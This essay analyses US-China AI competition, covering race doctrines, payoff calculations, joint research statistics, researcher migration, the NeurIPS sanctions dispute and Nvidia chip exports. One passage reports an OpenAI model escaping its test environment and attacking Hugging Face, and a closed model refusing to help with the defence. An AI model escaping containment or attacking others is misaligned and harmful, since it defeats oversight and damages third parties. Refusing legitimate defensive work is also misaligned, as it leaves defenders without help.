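American developers describe much the same technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects many of their statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is developing superintelligence as its only product. Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

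American and Chinese developers differ most clearly on whether a company that falls behind can catch up. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Liang told his investors nearly the opposite. Anthropic's prediction had not come true by spring 2026, when, by Graylin's estimate, Chinese models were still close behind.

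Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines, though many experts hedge between them:

- **Dominance:** the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else.
- **Extinction:** nobody can control superintelligence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.
- **Replacement:** AI takes over much of people's work but does not overturn the balance of power between countries.

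Most of what the Chinese companies say fits the replacement doctrine, but Liang and Wu both expect AI to improve itself, which is where the dominance doctrine also starts. If AI can do AI research, whoever has the best AI makes the fastest progress, and a small lead may keep growing. Liang accepts the first part of this reasoning but does not seem to think it leads to a monopoly.

### Is China racing to AGI?

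People who think China is not racing to AGI look mainly at its government. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about putting AI to use, with adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also stresses using AI across the economy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts these long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

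Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, cites an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university. The expert said there was some interest in AGI in China, but that it did not drive Communist Party policy or the decisions of many private and local investors.

Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 suggests the same. Rebecca Arcesati, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, reads the speech as expressing high hopes that robots and other "physical AI" will drive growth, provided that people keep the technology under firm control. Kristy Loke, who wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks that by centring his vision on openness, Xi implicitly rejected the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

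Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) offer a more cautious version of this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

People who think China is racing point to its leading companies and the state's growing interest in them. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent", but TMTPost reported that the "Big Fund", a state-backed investor in the chip industry, was due to be one of the lead investors in the same funding round. By July, according to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek was partly state-owned, and its valuation rested partly on expected state support. Liang's remark may still be accurate, since an investment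 is not a gift. The Low Down reports that he supplied 40% of the round's 50 billion yuan himself, which makes it less likely that the state now runs the company.

More telling evidence came in July 2026, when Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including some that companies had not yet released. Lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing models. Arcesati notes that the officials might be worried about safety or about losing know-how to foreigners. If the government keeps its best models at home for the second reason, it has started to treat them as a strategic prize.

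Releasing models openly can also help a country compete with its rivals. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

China's leading companies seem to be pursuing AGI, while its government mainly seems to want AI used widely. The government also has a growing stake in the companies, apparently in case AGI matters more than it expects. The evidence is stronger on policy than on private intentions, because Xi was speaking partly to foreign governments and one unnamed expert cannot speak for the Party. But if the government believed that the first to reach AGI would win everything, it would probably do more than buy part of DeepSeek. It would likely pool scarce chips in one or two labs and stop them from publishing. Liang complained that China's resources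 are instead spread thin across too many companies building the same kind of model.

By the same standard, the American government is not fully committed to a race either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But he allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a sign that the government has not raced consistently.

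### When does a shared goal become a shared interest?

Two developers with the same goal have converging interests only if one's success leaves the other better off. This is often true of knowledge. If a Chinese lab publishes a better way to train models, an American lab can use it too, the Chinese lab still has it, and both can build on it. The Chinese lab benefits in the same way when the American lab publishes.

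A finished model from one country can also help the other. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. A closed American model refused requests to help with the defence, so the defenders used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Loke takes this as evidence against the idea that one country's gain in AI is always the other's loss.

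She is right about that, but the incident shows only that Americans can benefit from a Chinese model that already exists and is free to download. It is not evidence of what a Chinese or American developer would do with a model that gave its owner power over others. If the first to build such a model could prevent anyone else from doing so, developers would have reason to hide their results, because publishing the method would give that power away. Under the dominance doctrine, therefore, a shared goal makes cooperation harder.

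AGI could be both useful knowledge and a strategic prize. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) proposes treating these as separate kinds of AGI. "Low AGI" is a product that companies sell to the public, and "high AGI" is a tool that states build for defence and intelligence. Max expects cooperation on low AGI to continue alongside conflict over high AGI, but rarely to reduce it. For example, Europe's reliance on Russian gas did not change how the Russian government saw NATO's expansion. Similarly, Chinese companies can use American research without making American officials any less afraid of Chinese AI.

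Max's point about trust is persuasive, but his division between two kinds of AGI looks too neat. He expects military systems to be closed and specialised, whereas a general system can, by definition, do many kinds of work. He also says that military programmes borrow from commercial ones. If the same model can write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network, governments will find it hard not to interfere with commercial systems.

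### Should democracies try to stay ahead?

Amodei has made one of the best-known arguments that democracies should reach powerful AI first. He set it out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), both of which Amadori and colleagues quote. Once AI can help to build better AI, he argues, a temporary lead may become a durable one. The lead would also bring military and economic strength, which an authoritarian government could use to threaten or undermine democracies. He therefore argues that a coalition of democracies should build the best models, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

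Aschenbrenner adds that a lead could make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and work on keeping its systems under control. With a rival close behind, it may feel that it has to keep up its pace.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead in this way. They write that the Trump administration talks about dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator within the United States. They add that China might attack before the American lead became decisive, although they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

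Their doubt about the administration is serious, but it does not defeat the argument for a lead. A lead gives a government the option to slow down, which it may not have if it is level with its rival, even if it wastes that option. How a country gets its lead matters more. Slowing its rival down, for example by restricting chips, leaves its own researchers as much time for safety as before, whereas speeding itself up uses the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei's argument therefore supports export controls better than it supports building AGI as fast as possible.

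Export controls may themselves make AI development less safe. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that labs short of chips are more likely to test their models less thoroughly. Chinese labs want more chips, so they have a motive to say this. But a lab with too little computing power has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end badly in three ways:

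1. The United States could lose it.
2. The race could lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each government could misjudge the other's strength, and a government that feared falling behind might act rashly in a crisis.
3. People could lose control of superintelligence, and then it would matter little which country had built it.

A race makes loss of control more likely, they say, because it leaves less time for safety research and makes American and Chinese researchers less willing to share what they learn. They also worry that talk of a race could start one. Even if China is not racing now, its leaders may decide they must if they believe the United States is. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, holds that the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States, some of whom may profit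 from it.

A defender of the race framing can reply that intentions change faster than capabilities. If DeepSeek or Alibaba came close to AGI, the Chinese government could take control of the work, whatever Xi had said about openness. An American government that waited for clear signs of a race might see them too late. This is a good reason to watch what Chinese labs can do and to stay somewhat ahead of them, but it does not justify cutting corners on safety, because an American system that escaped control would be just as dangerous as a Chinese one.

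### Openness or a race: a worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers helps show which beliefs divide the two sides. Suppose each country gains 6 if both develop AI openly, but if they race, the winner gains 10 and the loser gains nothing. A country then prefers to race only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. At 70%, for example, its expected gain from racing is 7.

Suppose racing also brings a risk of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 20, whoever wins. A 5% risk reduces the expected value of racing by 1, to 6, which equals the value of openness. Above 5%, openness is better again. The table gives this threshold for other chances of winning.

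| Chance of winning | Value of the race without a disaster | Risk of disaster above which openness is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Openness is better at any risk |
| 60% | 6 | 0% |
| 70% | 7 | 5% |
| 80% | 8 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 15% |
| 100% | 10 | 20% |

Even a country that is certain to win should prefer openness if racing carries more than a 20% risk of disaster. Openness has dangers too, since criminals can download an open model. If openness carried a 3% risk of the same disaster, it would be worth 5.4, and a country with a 70% chance of winning would prefer it only if racing carried a risk above 8%.

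Overconfidence can also cause a race. Each country may believe it has a 70% chance of winning, though they cannot both be right. Each then expects 7 from racing, even though the two together would get only 10 from a race and 12 from openness.

The result also depends on how much the winner can keep. Suppose the loser soon catches up, so that the winner gains 7 and the loser 4. At a 70% chance of winning, the race is then worth 6.1, and a disaster risk of just over 0.5% makes openness better. Liang seems to expect a world like this. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he assumes that AGI will be open and that the United States will keep its lead in capability for now. But a developer that is behind has reason to favour openness even if it thinks the winner will take everything, because it does not expect to win, so we cannot be sure that Liang would still publish his best models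 if DeepSeek were ahead.

The example has so far assumed that both countries make the same choice, but one could race in secret while using what the other publishes. If two equal countries both race, each has a 50% chance of being first and can expect 5, which is less than if both stay open. But if only one races, its chance might rise to, say, 80%. It could then expect 8, and the open country only 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

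If racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 55%, it is worth 5.5, less than the 6 from openness. Each country will then stay open if it is confident that the other will, as in the Stag Hunt. The game stops being a Stag Hunt when secrecy raises the chance above 60%, because racing alone is then worth more than openness. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones that keep their best models closed, which suggests that secrecy has brought little advantage so far. It could bring much more if self-improving models, which Liang and Wu want to build, allow a lead to grow.

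The effect of fearing a loss depends on what each country expects the other to do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Suppose that winning is worth 10, that losing is worth −10 instead of 0, and that a country is sure its rival will race. If it stays open, it has a 20% chance of winning and an expected payoff of −6. If it races too, its chance rises to 50% and its expected payoff to 0. It would therefore accept up to 30% more risk of a disaster that lowers its payoff by 20 in order to race. If it were sure that its rival would stay open, racing alone would give it an 80% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 6. Staying open would also be worth 6, so any extra risk of disaster would deter it from racing.

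## How closely do researchers in the two countries still work together?

American and Chinese developers benefit from each other's openness only if their researchers make use of it. Joint papers are the easiest sign of this to count. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), using Georgetown University data, reports that researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than researchers in any other two countries. But the two countries also publish the most AI research, so they would have many joint papers even if their researchers were somewhat wary of each other.

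### More joint papers, but fewer than expected

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to account for size. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and another 1,239,696 papers from outside AI that cite them. For each year, they built a network linking countries whose researchers wrote papers together, with each link weighted by the number of joint papers. They built a second set of networks from citations.

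Raw counts of joint papers can mislead. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers and about 5% of Italy's, so its tie with Tunisia was closer.

To judge each tie, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for every year. In these networks each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, but chance decides who works with whom. The average of the 500 gives the number of joint papers to expect between two countries. The z-score then measures how far the real number is from it:

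z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number varies from one random network to the next. A score of 0 means two countries work together as much as their overall activity predicts. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its score is above 2.

Collaboration can rise while the score falls, because the expected number of joint papers depends roughly on the product of the two countries' totals. In a simplified example with invented numbers, American researchers have 1,000 international joint papers and Chinese researchers have 200, out of 10,000 worldwide (counting each paper once for each country involved). The expected number of US-China papers is then 1,000 × 200 / 10,000 = 20. Some years later the totals are 4,000, 3,000 and 30,000, and the expected number is 400.

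| | Expected papers | Actual papers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| Later year | 400 | 300 | 25% |

Researchers in the two countries now write nearly 17 times as many papers together, but they are further below the expected number than before.

Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Since 2008, the United States and China have written more papers together and cited each other's work more than any other pair of countries. Both numbers have grown since the 1990s, but the expected numbers grew faster, so from 2000 to 2021 the actual numbers fell further and further below them.

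A research tie between two countries counts as significant here if it is busier than their size predicts. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across four continents. China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The tie between the United States and China was not significant, but the two may still work together a lot, because even the busiest tie in the world can be no busier than the countries' size predicts.

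The score's direction is also more informative than its size. In the formula that Gallo and colleagues use, the standard deviation for two countries that collaborate heavily is about as large as the expected value, so the score can hardly fall below −1 even if they stop collaborating altogether. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other methods, one of which corrects for this extra variation, and reached the same main conclusions.

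Gallo and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, because the score also falls if Chinese researchers find new partners elsewhere faster than they add American ones. Language and distance make some ties weaker than they would be in a random network, but neither has changed enough to explain a growing gap. Politics cannot fully explain it either, since the gap was already growing in the 2000s, long before the chip controls.

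Other countries have shifted in different directions. Among the 30 that publish the most AI research, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A few of these results depend on the method. Australia, for example, moves closer to China alone in the main analysis but closer to both countries in one of the checks.

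Researchers in countries with close ties to both the United States and China can pass ideas between American and Chinese researchers who no longer write papers together. But these countries also give each side other partners to work with, and in the research on trade and war, having alternatives made a break less harmful.

### What has happened since 2021

The collaboration data stop in 2021, before the first chip controls and before ChatGPT or DeepSeek became famous. Later evidence is patchier. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from a different database. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), she found that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has declined in recent years. This need not contradict Gallo and colleagues, because the number of joint papers can rise while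 their share falls.

The most recent count comes from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which tens of thousands of AI researchers attend every year. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 conference and found that 141 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. WIRED considers this a significant amount of collaboration.

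It looks small to me only if one forgets how papers get written.

That is about one paper in 38. Roughly three-quarters of the conference's authors work in one country or the other, but most research teams form inside a single laboratory or company. One year's count cannot show whether collaboration is growing or shrinking. It does contradict the impression of Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, who told The Wire China that there have been "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries.

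Researchers can also learn from each other without writing papers together. NeurIPS gave one of its best-paper awards in 2025 to Qwen-related work by Alibaba researchers, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the neural network design behind today's models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed other practices in the industry.

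Counts of joint papers also miss a great deal of contact, because they classify researchers by employer. If a Tsinghua University graduate who works at Google writes a paper with a colleague at Stanford, the paper counts as purely American.

### Where Chinese researchers work

Two studies have followed these researchers through the NeurIPS author lists. Both define a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from 2025 and compares them with a smaller sample from 2022.

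| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a first degree in China, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The change is too large to be sampling error, though NeurIPS authors are only part of the field. Companies that keep their best work secret present less at conferences, so the figures probably understate how many leading researchers work at American AI labs.

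Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of the Chinese researchers they tracked stayed in the United States. Their 2019 sample included 100 people who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The 87% stay rate is close to the roughly 90% that was usual among earlier Chinese doctoral students.

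The American share fell mainly because the number of researchers in China grew and more young Chinese researchers never left. In the same Carnegie Endowment data, the United States has 30 researchers of Chinese origin for every researcher of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. Among researchers in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points over the same three years.

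As a result, American institutions now rely more on people educated in China, while those people rely less on American institutions for a good career. By Hirschman's reasoning, a complete break would hurt the United States more than it would have a few years ago, and would hurt China less.

The ten who went back were unusually influential. Two founded startups, two took leading positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot makes the Kimi models. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and could have worked for Apple. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would regret it for the rest of his life if he did not try to start a company.

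More may follow him. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China. This is consistent with the high stay rate, since Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already settled in the United States by 2019. Newer graduates have fewer ties to the United States and better job options in China.

### What keeps researchers apart

In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. According to The Wire China, it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors charged several researchers in prominent cases, but many cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

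The programme ended in 2022, but researchers are still cautious. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he is very careful about contact with colleagues in China, although his research is public. Ren said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

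Visa rules affect a different group, the students and young researchers who have not yet arrived. Since 2018 the US government has adopted or proposed a series of restrictions on Chinese students. Many applicants waited so long for visa renewals that they did not know whether they could finish their degrees. The pandemic then closed the borders, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) adds that the second Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

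Some obstacles come from outside America. IJCAI, another large AI conference, met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. Chinese participants were the largest group, with 26% of registrations, but far fewer seem to have attended. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, told the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (*IJCAI 2026 复盘局*) that visa officers at the Guangzhou consulate had refused many applicants.

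According to The Wire China, the US government has restricted joint research with Chinese organisations, especially on advanced AI, as well as private investment in Chinese AI startups.

Chinese researchers also have better reasons to stay at home than they did ten years ago, when few organisations in China were doing research at the forefront of AI. The Carnegie Endowment thinks both this and the visa rules explain why more of them stay, but its data cannot separate the two. If suspicion in America were the main cause, we might expect more of the Chinese researchers already working there to have left. Their high stay rate, and the fact that the biggest change is among people who have yet to choose a country, suggest that visas and Chinese jobs matter more. This evidence is weak, though, because people with homes and tenured posts put up with a lot before they move.

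### The dispute at NeurIPS

In March 2026 NeurIPS became part of the political dispute. The foundation that runs it is in San Diego and has to obey American sanctions law. On 23 March the foundation announced in a handbook that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

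Chinese researchers and professional bodies protested at once. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, withdrew travel funding for the conference.

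Four days after publishing the handbook, NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had meant to apply only a narrower list, aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. But the association still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists. A former area chair, one of the researchers who oversee reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit papers. They feared that Chinese institutions would see submission as "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer.

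The IJCAI conference gives some evidence of how well such pressure works. The China Computer Federation had lowered it from an A grade to a B grade, and Chinese universities use these grades in promotions. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and the 雷峰网 report concludes that people may have overestimated the federation's influence. But a B grade earns some credit and carries no political stigma, so a boycott of NeurIPS could have a larger effect.

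NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris, according to NeurIPS (2026). Liu Tieyan is one of its invited speakers. An article on the Chinese web portal NetEase, *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (网易, 2026), describes him as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. The conference has therefore not split, but the dispute has given Chinese institutions a reason to prepare for a split. In the weeks after the ban, the association and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

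### Shared interest or shared careers?

Researchers in both countries would gain from open conferences, faster visas and the freedom to publish. Their shared interest in these research conditions does not automatically extend to what companies or governments do with the results.

Researchers who share methods can later become competitors. Yang wrote widely cited papers with leading researchers in the United States, and that experience probably made Moonshot a stronger rival to American companies. Most of the 87 who stayed have a stake in the success of American companies instead. A Chinese-born engineer at Google benefits when Google does well, including when it beats Alibaba. These researchers may want easier travel and friendlier relations, but being born in China does not give them a commercial interest in its success.

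The NeurIPS dispute tested whether researchers can defend their ties. They got the ban lifted within days, but they were opposing a private foundation that had misread its own legal duties and could back down without asking the US government to change anything. The Chinese association was harder to resist because it could affect their careers. One researcher in China told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit a paper, partly because his collaborators worked under different constraints. Researchers in this position know they have a shared interest, but acting on it may be too risky for them.

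Optimists can reply that personal ties are useful even when they do not change policy. People who have worked together find it easier to check a rumour or explain a result. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Yaqi Li argues that joint research on AI governance grew even as the two governments moved apart. This is a fair defence of keeping the ties, but it does not show that they will give governments more room to cooperate, which the optimistic argument requires.

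### Who gains when researchers move?

The movement of researchers is more contested than the exchange of papers, because both countries can use the same paper but cannot both employ the same researcher full-time. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample, the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers and China lost a net 1,729. The Chinese government has made recruiting scientists a national priority and introduced a new visa and generous research grants, though The Straits Times reports that it is struggling to attract foreigners.

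Some Americans object to the flow from the other direction. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, warns that the United States now risks falling behind the people it taught. Yang's career shows why this worries them. But the fair comparison is with what would have happened if American universities had turned those students away.

Suppose the United States had turned away 100 Chinese students and all of them had become researchers in China. China would then have had 100 researchers instead of the ten who returned from Sheehan and Zhuang's group. Admitting the students helped China only if an American education made each returnee worth more than ten times as much as a researcher trained at home. If half of a future group returned, an American education would still have to more than double their value for China to benefit, and the United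 States would gain the other half.

The calculation does not account for rejected students who would have gone to Europe or Singapore, the few returnees who may bring home unpublished methods worth more than their own labour, or the exceptional founder who can outweigh many ordinary researchers. Even so, shutting out Chinese students looks like a poor way to stay ahead of China. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend more certainty about visas and more spending on American schools.

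The balance is less clear for China. It loses many of its best graduates, but it has gained the founder of one of its leading AI companies and several senior professors. It also needs returnees less as it gets better at keeping young researchers at home. Both countries have probably gained from the exchange so far, with the United States gaining more people and China gaining more experience relative to what it had. A government that compares its gains with its rival's could still object.

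The next generation may have fewer of these ties. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a scholar at the Singapore research school RSIS, who expects well-known researchers and founders to keep moving across borders while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. Li says "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge people pick up by working side by side, stops moving. Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco can still read each other's papers the day they appear, but they can rarely learn from a paper which experiments failed before it or whom to call when the results look wrong.

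## What happened when the United States allowed AI chip sales to China?

Chip sales are a harder test of the optimistic argument than joint research, because both governments must approve sales of advanced AI chips, whereas researchers can share papers without permission. Companies on both sides wanted to trade, since Nvidia wanted the revenue and Chinese developers were short of computing power. From the summer of 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell two AI chips in China, first the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Few of either reached Chinese data centres. In the best quarter, licensed sales came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. About three weeks after that quarter ended, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

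### The H20: licences but few orders

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on how fast chips sold to China could calculate. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 does nearly seven times as many calculations a second but reads its memory only about 20% faster. Training a model takes an enormous amount of calculation, while running one depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but quite good for running them.

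In April 2025 the US government began to require licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which left Nvidia with chips and parts it had bought for Chinese customers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, according to a summary of its quarterly filing (Game Industry Library, 2025). In July the government changed course and started issuing licences. In August the Trump administration said that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell such chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

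The government did not write the 15% payment into law. According to Fortune (2025), Kress told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a company that paid could have faced a lawsuit.

Chinese officials, meanwhile, were pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips. Fortune reports that the officials questioned whether the chips were safe to use after Americans had discussed fitting them with back doors and "kill switches" to combat smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips contained either.

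Although Huang had put the Chinese market for 2025 at $50 billion, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under its H20 licences by 26 October that year. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress says large orders "never materialized" and blames geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

### The H200: approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

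On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. This time the government used an import tariff, which gave it a firmer legal basis for taking the money. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States, where they incurred the 25% tariff, before sending them on to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also changed its licensing rule. Instead of presuming that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China, it would judge each one separately, with extra security conditions.

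That same month, Chinese officials told technology companies to hold off on H200 orders. The Commerce Department kept approving sales, and by 11 May, three days before the Beijing summit, it had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports these figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon says all four companies have ties to the Chinese military.

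Two months after the summit, hardly any of the chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House committee on 14 July that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler himself had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

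The Chinese government relaxed its position slightly in August and began to grant import licences case by case. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* identifies ByteDance and Tencent as the first two recipients. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of the chips the United States allowed it to buy outside the mainland. Most of those chips had to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

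By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

On 20 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent explained the low sales differently. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" because they were trying to build their own chips. He was right that China had bought little, but he made it sound as if Chinese companies did not want the chips. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips to customers who had no use for them, and AsiaOne reports that the Chinese government was blocking large-scale imports despite demand from technology companies.

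### What Nvidia earned

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China, or 13% of its revenue. The licences restored little of that business, as the table shows. The totals come from Nvidia's results.

| Quarter ending | Licensed AI chip sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | None (H20) | $46.7 billion | 0% |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million (H20) | $57.0 billion | 0.1% |
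| 26 July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion (H200) | $96.2 billion | Under 1% |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion (H200 and related chips) | $115.8 billion | 2.1% |

The July 2026 figure is an upper limit, because TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports only that the first H200s made up less than 1% of the $89 billion in data-centre revenue. The last figure is from Kress, quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It shows that sales were growing fast and that Kessler's "very few" was out of date by the autumn.

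If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips. That estimate fits reports that several companies received about 10,000 each, and is about a tenth of the number the Commerce Department had approved by May.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to explain. At the same prices, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia reported earning from all its licensed H200 sales to China. Nvidia may still own most of them, or it may have sold them to intermediaries and not counted them as Chinese sales. The two people may also have overestimated the total. The reports that Chinese customs held back many chips are credible, but the exact number is doubtful.

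### Why the US government restricted Nvidia

The American government limits Nvidia's sales to China because they could strengthen the Chinese military. Gowa gave the same reason for limiting trade with any adversary, that it could strengthen the adversary's armed forces. This concern has some basis. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* says that anyone can find the Chinese military's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware online, and cites Georgetown University researchers Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul in support.

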